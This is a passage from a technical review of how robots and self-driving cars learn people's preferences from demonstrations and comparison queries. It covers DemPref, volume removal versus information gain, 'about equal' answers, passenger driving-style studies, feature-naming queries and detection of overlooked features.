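DemPref uses this as the prior for the comparisons, which it chooses by volume removal. In the simulations in Bıyık's dissertation, $\beta^D$ was 0.02 and the parameter for comparisons was 1, so the software treated a demonstration as much less reliable than an answer.

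The probability of a demonstration should have a denominator covering every trajectory the person could have produced, just as the choice formula has a term for every option. That denominator depends on the weights, but DemPref's update treats it as a constant. Suppose the passenger in the worked example had demonstrated trajectory B, whose highest score, 0.9, is for lane keeping. The update would then favour lane keeping most, even if every trajectory the passenger could have driven also scored 0.9 on it. Later comparisons can correct this only if they include trajectories that differ in lane keeping.

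Even so, starting with demonstrations greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed in simulation. One demonstration and ten comparisons aligned the learned weights with the true ones as well as 30 comparisons alone did in the driving task, 35 in a lunar lander task and 20 in the reaching task. Three demonstrations helped further in the first two tasks, at least early on, but did worse than one in the reaching task. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations on the arm, where several poor ones concentrate the prior in the wrong place.

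They also tried keeping the demonstration as an extra option in every question. The person ranks all the options, and the winner takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor. Ranking itself also helped, since the software learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five.

### Fifteen people and a real arm

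The user study compared DemPref with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from demonstrations alone. Fifteen people, six of whom had experience in robotics, trained the robot with both methods, in an order that varied between participants. They steered the gripper with a keyboard. For DemPref they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparison queries, without the ranking step, and for the other method they gave five demonstrations. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers because, with a simulated user, both methods came about equally close to the true weights.

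The robot then learned in simulation to maximise each utility, and participants watched three resulting movements per method on the real arm, in a different layout from the one used for teaching. They judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred DemPref for training a robot on a similar task (p = 0.0201 for both). The demonstration-only robot often did not reach for the goal. Its learned utility gave too much weight to avoiding the block, and in one of the test layouts the block stood closer to the robot, so staying away from the block gave a higher utility than reaching the goal.

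People found neither method significantly easier than the other (p = 0.297). Many struggled with the keyboard, and one found the demonstration-only system difficult for someone not "kinetically gifted". But each DemPref question took about 45 seconds to generate, so people spent about 11 minutes of a roughly half-hour session waiting.

The researchers told participants what the robot was supposed to do, so the study shows how well each method conveys a stated task and gives less evidence about personal taste. No group answered only comparisons, so the evidence that the demonstration helps comes from the simulations.

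One participant had trouble understanding the questions and wanted to know, for example, which trajectory avoided the collision better. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) later tried attaching an explanation to each question. A question can also be hard because its two options are nearly the same, and volume removal can favour such questions.

### Why volume removal can prefer identical options

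*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that picks up plates and has to learn how fast a person wants it to move. It treats every speed from 0 to 10 m/s as equally likely to be the person's favourite. The robot asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s because a reliable answer would rule out half the speeds, but nobody can see the difference between the two.

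The flaw can be proved in general. Take a question with $K$ options, and let $\bar p_q$ be the probability of answer $q$, averaged over the current distribution of weights. Answer $q$ removes a share $1-\bar p_q$ of the volume on average and occurs with probability $\bar p_q$, so the expected removal is

$$\sum_q \bar p_q\,(1-\bar p_q) = 1 - \sum_q \bar p_q^{\,2}.$$

The probabilities add up to one, so the sum of their squares is smallest when each equals $1/K$. That sum is then $K \times 1/K^2 = 1/K$, so no question can score more than $1 - 1/K$, or ½ for two options. If the robot shows $K$ copies of the same trajectory, people are equally likely to pick each copy, whatever their weights. Every $\bar p_q$ is then $1/K$, and the question gets the maximum score even though the robot learns nothing from the answer.

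The proof requires answer probabilities that add up to one, as they do in the logistic formula but not in the simplified likelihood from the original highway work. That likelihood assigns a value of 1 to both answers when the options are identical, so such a question removes no volume and scores zero. The failure therefore affects volume removal with the logistic model but not the original version.

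Even with the logistic model, volume removal often worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, which searches over trajectories and usually stops at a locally best question before it finds the global optimum, which is a useless question. A more thorough search could therefore produce worse questions.

### Information gain

Their replacement is to choose the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain can be written in two ways:

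$$I(w;q\mid Q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(w\mid q,Q)\big] = H(q\mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w,Q)\big].$$

The two are equal because both come from the average of $\log_2 \frac{P(w,q)}{P(w)P(q)}$. Writing the joint probability $P(w,q)$ as $P(q)P(w\mid q)$ gives the version with uncertainty about the weights, and writing it as $P(w)P(q\mid w)$ gives the version with uncertainty about the answer.

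The second version shows why the criterion favours easy questions. $H(q\mid Q)$ is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. $\mathbb{E}_w[H(q\mid w,Q)]$ is the person's uncertainty, or how unpredictable the answer would be even if the weights were known. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. The criterion needs no separate bonus for easiness, because an answer the person gives almost at random carries little information.

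The cautious and hurried passengers from the worked example illustrate the difference. The table gives scores for three questions, assuming both passengers are equally likely and $\beta = 1$. In the last question, the passenger chooses between a car that makes full progress with no gap and a car that keeps a full gap but makes no progress.

| Options | Expected volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
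|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | 0.5000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Trajectories A and B | 0.4997 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Full progress or full gap | 0.4963 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Volume removal ranks the questions in the reverse order. All three scores are close to ½ because the score depends only on how evenly the answers split, and identical options split them perfectly. The last question is the most useful, but it ranks lowest because one answer is slightly more likely than the other.

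As before, the software averages over $M$ sampled weight vectors,

$$\frac1M\sum_{q}\sum_{w} P(q\mid Q,w)\,\log_2\frac{P(q\mid Q,w)}{\bar p_q},$$

which takes about as much computation as volume removal. The criterion has lasted. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses it with neural-network rewards, and its contribution is a way to sample plausible networks, since the average needs samples.

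In 2019 the researchers claimed that asking the most informative question each time has the same kind of guarantee as volume removal. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, say that the method has no such guarantee. Information has diminishing returns when the questions are fixed in advance, but an unexpected answer can make a later question more informative. They add that the guarantee for volume removal is also of little use for judging learning, because it concerns the distribution before rescaling.

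Their 2021 article also compares collecting demonstrations before the questions with collecting them after. A demonstration provides the same information either way, but a robot that already has it can choose better questions. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. The demonstration was the trajectory that scored best for the simulated user among those in 500,000 pairs, which is better than most people could manage with a keyboard.

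### Letting people say "about equal"

A person who sees no difference between two options has to guess if the software insists on a choice. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add a third answer, "about equal", and a parameter $\delta \ge 0$ for the smallest difference that a person notices. The probabilities become

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta + U(B) - U(A)}},\qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B),$$

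and $P(B)$ has the same form as $P(A)$ with the options swapped. At $\delta = 0$, nobody answers "about equal" and the ordinary model returns. With $\delta = 1$, two options of equal utility get that answer 46% of the time and each option is picked 27% of the time. For the cautious passenger, who values B at 0.5 more than A, the figures are 44% for "about equal", 38% for B and 18% for A.

An "about equal" answer is also informative, because it implies that the weights give the two trajectories similar utilities. When the researchers discarded these answers in simulation, learning was slower in the driving, ball-tossing and reaching tasks. Offering this answer also partly fixes volume removal, because two identical trajectories no longer get the maximum score. With $\delta = 1$ they score 0.64, below the maximum of 0.67 for three possible answers, since "about equal" is more likely than either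 choice.

People differ in how small a difference they notice. In another simulation, each user had a different $\delta$ between 0 and 2, which the software had to learn along with the weights. Learning was slower than with a known $\delta$ but faster than without the option.

### When to stop asking

Each question takes the person time, so at some point another answer is not worth having. Suppose a question has a cost $c(Q)$, measured in bits. The software finds the question with the highest $I(w;q\mid Q) - c(Q)$ and stops asking if that value is negative. If $c(Q)$ were 0.1 bits for every question in the worked example, the robot would ask about full progress or full gap but not about A and B.

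The argument for stopping there is that several answers together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if asked now, because their information overlaps. If even the best question isn't worth asking, no list of questions is either. Like the guarantee, this argument applies to a list fixed in advance. A robot that picks its second question after hearing the first answer may sometimes gain by continuing, if that answer makes a much better question possible. The rule is therefore a sensible approximation, although the paper presents it as optimal.

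The cost can cover more than time. In one test Bıyık and colleagues used

$$c(Q) = \epsilon - |\psi_{\text{largest}}| + |\psi_{\text{second largest}}|,$$

where the last two terms are the largest and second-largest differences in any feature. A question is cheaper if its options differ mainly in one respect, which should make it easier to interpret. Someone still has to set $\epsilon$, the exchange rate between a person's effort and bits of information. The researchers used 100 simulated users to find the value at which sessions would end once the alignment had settled, and tested it on 100 others. The rule stopped close to the best point in all four simulated tasks, and a flat cost per question gave similar results. Real people did not take part in this test, and their patience would probably vary more.

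### Easier questions and faster learning

The simulations compared information gain with volume removal on an abstract linear system, the highway car, a ball-tossing robot and the Fetch arm. For each task, the software picked questions from a ready-made list of 500,000, and 100 simulated users with random weights answered them. Information gain learned faster in all four tasks, with and without the "about equal" option. Users also chose the option with lower utility less often under information gain, especially in the early questions. They made only slightly fewer of these errors than with random questions, so most of the difference came from volume removal choosing harder questions.

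Choosing questions from a list may have put volume removal at a disadvantage, because checking every question is more likely to turn up the near-identical pairs that it scores highest. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for the first three tasks with a continuous search over the robot's actions, and information gain still performed better.

In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the simulated car and ball tosser, and 12 answered questions about the physical Fetch. Before starting, they ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. After every question, they rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

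| Outcome | Simulated car | Ball tosser | Fetch arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gain questions easier to answer | yes, p < 0.005 | yes, p < 0.005 | yes, p < 0.005 |
| Significantly fewer pairs that people could not tell apart | yes, p < 0.05 | yes, p < 0.005 | no |
| People preferred the behaviour learned from those questions | yes, p < 0.05 | yes, p < 0.05 | not tested |

The study did not test the learned behaviour on the arm because finding the best trajectory would have taken too much computation. For simplicity, the arm moved straight to its final position, and its speed was no longer a feature. The physical robot therefore provides evidence only about how easy the questions were to answer, and the evidence that easier questions lead to better behaviour comes from the two simulations. Participants had to choose one of the two options every time, so the study did not test an "about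 equal" answer with people. They also ranked the features first, which probably made their answers more consistent than those of someone at home.

### How the question affects the fit of the model

Under the noisy-rational model, people are likely to make mistakes when two utilities are close. Such a mistake does little harm, because the weights hardly change whichever answer the person gives. The question mostly wastes time and attention. But the model also assumes that people who can't decide answer almost at random, with a slight lean toward the video with higher utility. Someone who sees no difference may always pick the first video, and the model doesn't account for this habit.

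People make fewer mistakes on easier questions, but each mistake has a larger effect. Suppose the passenger is cautious and taps the wrong button. On the question about A and B, the probability of the cautious weights falls from 0.50 to 0.39. On the easier question, about full progress or full gap, it falls to 0.25. Under the model, the passenger makes a mistake 27% of the time on the easier question and 38% of the time on A and B. If real slips have little to do with difficulty, for example because the person isn't looking, the information gain calculation will overestimate how reliable the easy answers are. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its model of the person.

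In that model, the logistic formula makes a choice easier whenever the difference in utility grows, which looks doubtful even for attentive people. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people are also unreliable when two options are too different to have any common ground for comparison. In their model, each person has an ideal point among the options, and the noise in judging an option grows with its distance from that point. The most informative question then offers two options on either side of the current estimate of the ideal, a moderate distance apart. They tried this on synthetic data, text summaries and the tuning of a simulated mobile robot, but they assume the claim about people and do not measure it. If it is right, the question about full progress or full gap may be harder than the table suggests, because a person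 has to weigh a dangerous drive against a car that never gets anywhere.

Easy questions can also mislead people about what the robot knows. In 2021 Bıyık and colleagues cited a study by Habibian and others in which questions chosen by information gain could make people think the robot had not understood something it had learned. Information gain favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict, so a person who judges the robot by its questions mostly sees what it is still unsure about.

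## How passengers want to be driven

Most adults can drive, whereas few people can steer a robot arm well with a keyboard, so learning a driving style from demonstrations looks easy. A self-driving car could record its owner for a week, infer a utility from the recordings and drive the same way. This assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption by letting people experience their own driving as passengers, without telling them whose it was.

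### A ride in one's own driving

Fifteen students first drove a simulated 9.6-mile track, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The track included 14 driving tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning left at a traffic light, and the researchers asked the students to treat speed limits as they normally would. On a later date, the students returned as passengers and rode through six of the tasks, which the researchers merged into four. For each of these four, they experienced four driving styles in random order: an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's and their own. They rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

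In a pilot, one participant recognised their own driving because the car stopped early at a junction, as it had when they drove with the simulator's brake too tight. To disguise the driving better, the researchers then changed the brake and steering settings, replaced the scenery and the other cars, and reordered the tasks. They also smoothed out the sideways wobble on the expressway without changing the distances to other cars. They avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout both sessions.

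Basu and colleagues compared driving styles by giving each drive a defensiveness score. The score was the average of several normalised features, such as the time gap to the car ahead, the distance at which braking began and the speed in a turn. Of the 15 participants, 13 scored between the aggressive and defensive styles, which the researchers had recorded themselves.

Overall, people preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = .0121), but the difference was significant in only two of the four tasks. Nine of the 15 people preferred a different style on at least one task, and the other six preferred their own on every task. The evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test used about 60 pairs of scores, roughly four from each person, and answers from the same person are not independent.

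| Task | Score of the aggressive car | Score of the defensive car | What people preferred, relative to their own driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change behind a slowing car, then back | −0.77 | −0.22 | More aggressive on average, not significant |
| Lane change with a fast car approaching, then back into steady traffic | −0.89 | 1.33 | More defensive, significant |
| Left turn at a traffic light | −1.82 | 0.77 | More defensive, significant |
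| Right turn on green | −1.49 | 0.72 | No significant difference |

The first task is odd because the two reference cars drove almost alike. Several participants had driven more defensively than the "defensive" car, so any of them who liked that car best counted as preferring a more aggressive style than their own. One of these participants, riding in a copy of their own lane change, said the car left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably".

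That remark fits the study's other finding. On each task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness of the preferred style and the supposed own style had a correlation of .86. But 46% to 67% were wrong about which style was theirs, and the correlation between their supposed style and their actual one was only .40.

Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. They call the correlation between people's perceived and actual driving styles small, but people did have some idea of their own style, since guessing among four would be wrong 75% of the time. The correlation between liking a ride and finding it similar to one's own driving has a simpler explanation. People gave both ratings in the same interview, and someone who has just enjoyed a ride may say that it felt like their own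 driving. Either way, a car that drives in the preferred style will probably seem familiar to its owner.

Twelve of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and the other three were 30 or 31. Those with a year or less of driving experience could not use the simulator properly. The simulator did not move, which may have affected how people perceived speed. The one participant who complained about this had said beforehand that the feeling of acceleration was part of the fun of driving. People also chose from only four styles, so the study shows which of the four they liked best but not what they would ideally want.

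### Surveys, moving cabins and a real road

Researchers at Florida Atlantic University surveyed 352 people about their driving, without giving them a ride in a self-driving car. According to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021), the survey asked about their own speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking, and then what they would expect of a self-driving car. Most wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they did, but people who said they trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars wanted it to drive as they did. Many people misjudge their own driving style, so these answers probably describe how they believe they drive.

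More aggressive drivers still expected a slightly more aggressive car. If that holds on the road, a person's own driving is useful evidence about how they want to be driven, as long as the learner allows for a difference between the two.

Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, used a simulator that moves. Fourteen people sat in the cabin of a VW Golf on a platform that moves in six directions, surrounded by a 210-degree projection. They first drove on a simulated motorway themselves, then rode in automated mode and adjusted the car's driving style on a dashboard display until it felt comfortable. The style they chose was slower and smoother than their own driving, kept closer to the lane centre and left longer gaps. This was true of both conservative and aggressive drivers.

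Some of that difference may come from the automation. A lane-keeping controller will be steadier than a human driver whatever the passenger selects. The display let people change when the car began to overtake, how hard it cornered and when it moved back in, but not how well it stayed centred. The longer gaps are better evidence of what passengers prefer.

Shah and colleagues also report that manual and preferred driving tended to be opposites, with mostly negative cosine similarities between their standardised features. If they standardised both conditions together, a general shift towards caution would produce negative values even if aggressive drivers did not want especially timid cars.

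In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (2026), Peng, Öztürk and colleagues drove 27 people aged over 60 around a 7 km loop of real road in Delft, in a van that seemed to drive itself. A trained driver sat behind a partition, and the passengers saw the road on screens. Based on interviews about comfort after the ride, the researchers recommended smooth, cautious and anticipatory driving. However, every driver had been told to drive that way, so the passengers experienced no alternative. The study also did not record how the passengers themselves drive.

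These newer studies agree with the original one, but the moving-simulator study had one participant fewer and the road study had no comparison. One of the earlier experiments that Peng and colleagues review is an exception. In 2018 Hartwich and others found that drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with familiar automated styles, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred a style faster than their own. Perhaps people want something closer to ordinary driving than their own habits, which for a hesitant older driver would mean going faster. A rule that always made the car more defensive than its owner would suit the students but not some older drivers.

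### What a demonstration would teach

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people demonstrate the behaviour they want. The noisy-rational model allows for random errors in demonstrations, which can average out over more examples. But if a person drives one way and wants to be driven another, the error is consistent, and more examples make the learner more confident in the wrong preferences.

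Suppose the passenger from the worked example is cautious as a passenger, with weights (1, 2, 0.5), but hurried at the wheel, with weights (2, 0.5, 0.5). In ten situations like the original one, she drives trajectory A, the quick one with the small gap. If the software treats each drive as a choice of A over B with $\beta = 1$, the probability it assigns to the cautious weights falls from 0.50 to about 0.01. She would then have to answer B to ten or eleven questions in a row to bring that probability back to about 0.50.

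Lowering the rationality parameter for demonstrations, as DemPref did for the robot arm, slows this process but does not change its direction. Demonstrations are still a sensible start for conveying what nearly everybody wants, such as staying on the road. But Basu concludes in her dissertation that users' own demonstrations are not an adequate basis for learning the trade-off between speed and distance.

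Comparisons avoid the problem because the person judges the car's behaviour instead of producing it. A passenger doesn't need to know her own style or be able to drive in the style she wants. But she has to judge a ride by watching it, and two videos on a screen convey less of the ride than even a stationary simulator. Passengers could also adjust the style directly, as Shah and colleagues' participants did, or ask for it. The driving model in *Drive My Way* (2026), for example, accepts instructions such as "conservative" or "aggressive".

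### Asking which feature mattered

Even if comparisons are the better evidence, each one provides little information. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), after choosing a trajectory, people also said which feature was most responsible for their choice.

Their simulated car had seven features: closeness to the lane centre, closeness to the road edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane, and a penalty for reversing. For the second answer they used another version of the noisy-rational model. With $\psi_f$ as the difference between the two options in feature $f$, the probability that the person names that feature is

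$$P(f) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta^F w_f\,|\psi_f|\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(\beta^F w_i\,|\psi_i|\right)},$$

where $\beta^F$ is a separate rationality parameter for this kind of answer. People are likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and also differs a lot between the options.

In the worked example, trajectories A and B differ by 0.3 in progress and 0.4 in gap, and are equal in lane keeping. With $\beta^F = 1$, the cautious passenger names the gap with probability 0.49, and the hurried one with probability 0.30. Choosing B alone raises the probability of the cautious weights from 0.50 to 0.61. Choosing B and naming the gap raises it to 0.71, so naming the gap adds about as much evidence as choosing B.

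Under the formula, the cautious passenger names lane keeping 22% of the time, even though both cars keep their lane equally well. This falls to 4% at $\beta^F = 3.8$, the value Basu and colleagues estimated from a few real users. The formula would also make a feature with a negative weight, such as closeness to the road edge, look unimportant, however much the person cared about it. The version the researchers used to estimate $\beta^F$ avoids the problem with negative weights by taking the absolute value of the whole product.

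They also assume that the two answers are independent once the weights are known. A passenger who picks A and names the gap would then give two pieces of evidence that almost exactly cancel, leaving the cautious weights at 0.50. They make this assumption deliberately, because a person can misjudge which car is better and still be right about what matters. They also mention the alternative of allowing only features whose contribution has the same sign as the choice.

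The software used volume removal to choose its questions from about 7,000 prepared ones. Each trajectory was the best under one of 19 plausible sets of weights in one of 40 traffic situations, so people never had to compare two absurd drives. Basu and colleagues noticed that their method favoured pairs with small differences in only a few features. They thought this made people's answers about features more useful, but it may also reflect the weakness of volume removal that was later found with the robot arm.

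In the pilot, the researchers estimated a rationality parameter $\beta$ of 5.65 for comparisons where people also named a feature and 1.6 where they did not. They took this as a sign that people compare more accurately when they also name a feature, and most users agreed. But $\beta$ measures accuracy relative to the difference in utility. A person with $\beta = 1.6$ picks the better of two options that differ by 1 in 83% of cases, and a person with $\beta = 5.65$ does as well when the options differ by 0.28. The estimate would therefore also rise if the questions had smaller differences in utility and people made just as many mistakes.

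### Feature answers in simulation and in the lab

The simulations covered 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions. With users who never made mistakes, feature answers raised the probability assigned to the true weights, improved alignment and reduced regret. The gain in alignment was the least certain (p = .02). The improvements remained when simulated users made mistakes at the rates estimated in the pilot. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that these results are to be expected, because the simulated users answered by the same formula that the learner assumed, so extra information was unlikely to hurt.

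The researchers tested what happens when the learner is wrong about the person by varying how reliably simulated users named features, while the learner kept assuming a reliability value of 2.5. When users named features at random, the learner performed about as well as with comparisons alone, and at best it performed as well as with perfect users. A learner that assumes modest reliability therefore loses little when it is wrong.

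They then let simulated users say "I don't know" when no feature stood out. For one set of true weights and 40 questions, this raised the total probability of weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to at least 0.8. Teaching the learner when to expect this answer, so that it could avoid such questions, lowered the total to 0.23, roughly what comparisons alone achieved. They suspect that volume removal works poorly with this more realistic model of the person. Unlike the robot arm's learner with its "about equal" answers, this one also skipped the feature update whenever a user said "I don't know".

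Ten students then answered 20 questions of each kind, and the software learned two utilities for each student. In ten new traffic situations, the students compared the best trajectory under each utility. They picked the trajectory from the utility learned with feature answers 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on whether they would like to ride in the car and on its mix of safety and efficiency (p < .001 for both).

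Both methods used the same number of questions, but the questions with a feature part provided twice as many answers. The study did not measure learning per minute of a person's time, so 30 or 40 plain comparisons might have been a fairer baseline. Participants didn't seem to mind the extra work, rating the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.9 for making the car's workings clearer. The method requires features that people can understand, as most hand-written ones are, and it can only offer features that an engineer has already listed.

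### When the weights change on the road

Naming features speeds up the search for one set of weights, but the study of the disguised styles raised doubt about whether there is only one. The difference between people's own driving and the style they preferred depended significantly on the driving task (p = .0101), and Basu and colleagues concluded that preferences change with the context. This finding alone is not evidence against fixed weights, because a car with fixed weights also drives differently at a junction and on a motorway, where the trajectories available to it have different features. The defensiveness score also combined different features in different tasks, and in one task the defensive car was barely defensive.

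Fixed weights fail if the trade-off between features changes with the situation, for instance if passengers accept a smaller gap to save a second in one situation but not in another. Peng and colleagues cite Carlowitz and others (2024), who found that passengers prefer gentle braking but accept harder braking when they understand that the car is yielding to a pedestrian who has appeared unexpectedly. One weight on deceleration cannot represent both attitudes. An engineer could add a feature for braking without an evident reason, provided the car can detect what the passenger has noticed. In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, a simulator study, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues (2022) also found that the preferred style depends on the scenario and on how much the person trusts the car.

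Preferences can also change with mood. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a passenger whose car slows down to let another car merge. The other car cuts in sharply and then drives slowly. The next time someone tries to merge, the passenger would rather close the gap. Two separate comparison queries would record a preference for yielding and a preference for blocking, but not the event that changed the passenger's preference.

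Their solution is to keep the person in the story. A hierarchical query begins with a clip that sets the mood. The person then compares two continuations of it, and the next pair continues from whichever one they picked. The model has two modes, such as cooperative and competitive, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. It uses a third set of weights, $\alpha$, to predict the person's mode from the clip they have just seen, $\xi_{i-1}$:

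$$P(a_i) = p_i\,P(a_i \mid w_1) + (1-p_i)\,P(a_i \mid w_2),\qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha^\top\phi(\xi_{i-1})}}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer to the $i$-th comparison and $p_i$ is the probability that the person is in the first mode. Suppose the first mode has the cautious weights and the second the hurried ones, and the passenger is cautious with probability 0.9 after an uneventful clip but only 0.3 after another car cuts in. She then picks B over A with probability 0.60 and 0.47, respectively. A learner that ignored what came before would see B chosen about 53% of the time and infer that she has almost no preference between the two cars.

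The general model also includes a table of how likely people are to move from one mode to another. For example, a defensive person may be more likely to become neutral than aggressive. For the experiments, the researchers set every entry to one half. This simplifies the formula but makes the mode depend only on the last clip. A person who was calm a moment ago is therefore no more likely to be calm now than one who was furious, which seems unrealistic.

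With five features, the learner must find 15 numbers instead of five, and the posterior is no longer log-concave. Swapping the labels of the two modes doesn't change any probability, so the researchers had to impose an order on the modes. They selected questions by volume removal, though Bıyık notes that information gain would also work. Basu's dissertation reports the alignment after 600 hierarchical queries (1,200 answers), averaged over five simulated users who never made mistakes.

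| Weights | Active selection | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| First mode | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Second mode | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Switching between modes | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Active selection helped with only one of the three sets of weights. In a further test, the learner found a mode's weights faster when the simulated user spent more time in that mode. When users made random mistakes, the learner needed about 2,000 queries, and the switching weights still converged slowly. No passenger will answer that many queries, so the user study began with a distribution learned from 50 hierarchical queries and then personalised it for each of ten people.

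These people watched an opening clip and then rated five continuations by how much they would like to ride in the car. Two continuations followed the weights learned for the two modes, two followed altered versions of those weights, and one followed weights drawn much further from them. The continuations that followed the learned weights had the highest ratings, and this result was statistically significant.

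But each person's weights were almost the same in the two modes, and the average utilities under the two modes differed by 6% to 12%. Those percentages are only a rough guide, because they depend on where each feature has its zero. There was no sign of a switch in the ratings either. People sometimes preferred the first mode's driving and sometimes the second's, but their preferences had no significant connection to the mode that the model assigned them.

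Basu and colleagues offer two reasons. Legal driving covers only a small part of the space of possible weights, and most of their questions went into finding that part, so they would have needed more questions to tell apart two moods that both lead to legal driving. The simulator may also have been too unrealistic to make anyone angry. Another possibility is that these ten people didn't change their preferences after a few seconds of rude driving on a screen. The study didn't include a comparison car with a single set of weights learned from the same number of answers, so it can't show whether the second mode improved anyone's ride.

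## Carrying coffee past people: features that users overlook

A demonstration can also mislead because the person wasn't thinking about everything that matters to her. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a mug of coffee has to keep the mug upright, the arm low, and both well away from the laptop and anyone nearby. If she concentrates on keeping the mug upright, her demonstrations will pass people at varying distances, and an ordinary learner will infer that she hardly minds how close the coffee gets to them.

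In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot detect such gaps and ask for more demonstrations. Later that year, in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues had it ask for comparisons instead, because the person had already struggled to demonstrate the overlooked features.

### Indifference and neglect look the same

Merker and colleagues replace the single rationality parameter with one for each feature, so that the probability of a demonstrated trajectory is

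$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k \beta_k\, w_k\, \phi_k(\xi)\Big),$$

where $\beta_k$ measures how consistently the person attends to feature $k$.

Only the products $\beta_k w_k$ appear in the formula. With a single $\beta$, the data determine the weights up to scale, but with a separate $\beta$ for each feature, they don't even determine the ratios between the weights. Suppose the cautious passenger from the worked example, with weights (1, 2, 0.5) on progress, gap and lane keeping, drives with rationality parameters of 2, 0.25 and 1. The products are (2, 0.5, 0.5), which are the weights of the hurried passenger with $\beta = 1$, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two passengers.

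Demonstrations can still show which features the person controlled. If she always kept the mug level, its tilt will vary little between demonstrations. To decide how much variation counts as a lot, the researchers simulated demonstrators for every possible subset of features a person might care about, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator cared about it and when they didn't. Bayes' rule then gives the most probable set of features that the real person did not control.

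People also leave irrelevant things to chance, so high variation alone does not show that a feature matters. The researchers therefore asked a language model, GPT-5.2, whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. The two checks sort the features into three groups.

| Group | Example from the coffee task | What happens to its weight before the first question |
|---|---|---|
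| Well taught | Tilt of the mug | Keeps the estimate from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Distance to the person | Loses its estimate, so all values start out equally likely |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Starts close to zero |

The variation test can also go wrong in the other direction. If the person at the table always sat in the far corner, the arm's distance to them might hardly change, and the software could wrongly classify that feature as well taught even though the demonstrations never tested it.

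### Editing the prior

The software summarises the posterior from the demonstrations as a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, and edits it group by group. For well-taught features it keeps the mean and the spread. For underspecified features it sets the precision (the inverse of the variance) to zero, which makes the prior flat. For an irrelevant feature it sets the mean to zero and the precision to $c\,\tau$, where $\tau$ is the median precision among the well-taught features and $c$ is the share of ten identical queries in which the language model called the feature irrelevant. If all ten queries agree, the prior constrains the feature's weight to near zero about as tightly as the demonstrations constrain a typical well-taught weight.

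With this prior, the method can still choose questions by information gain, as with the home robot arm. Information gain now favours questions about the underspecified features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them. The standard method starts from the unedited posterior, so it must use its first questions to correct errors from the demonstrations.

### Telling people what to look at

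The second use of the three groups is to tell the person which feature the robot is unsure about and ask her to focus on it. The choice model changes accordingly. With $\psi_k$ as the difference between options A and B in feature $k$,

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_k \beta_k\, w_k\, \psi_k\right)},$$

and the software sets $\beta_k$ to zero for every feature that the explanation does not name. It assumes that the person ignores the rest completely.

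Suppose a passenger comparing trajectories A and B follows an instruction to focus on the gap, which is 0.4 larger in B. With $\beta = 1$ for the gap, the cautious passenger picks B with probability 0.69 and the hurried one with probability 0.55, compared with 0.62 and 0.40 when they considered everything. Both now lean towards B because both like a larger gap, and a choice of B raises the probability of the cautious weights to only 0.56 instead of 0.61. The answer is cleaner evidence that the gap matters, but it no longer shows how much progress the passenger would give up for a larger one.

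Zeroing the other features also makes the language model's mistakes hard to correct. If this person does care about the apple, her answers to the explained questions give the software no evidence of it.

### Two simulated arm tasks

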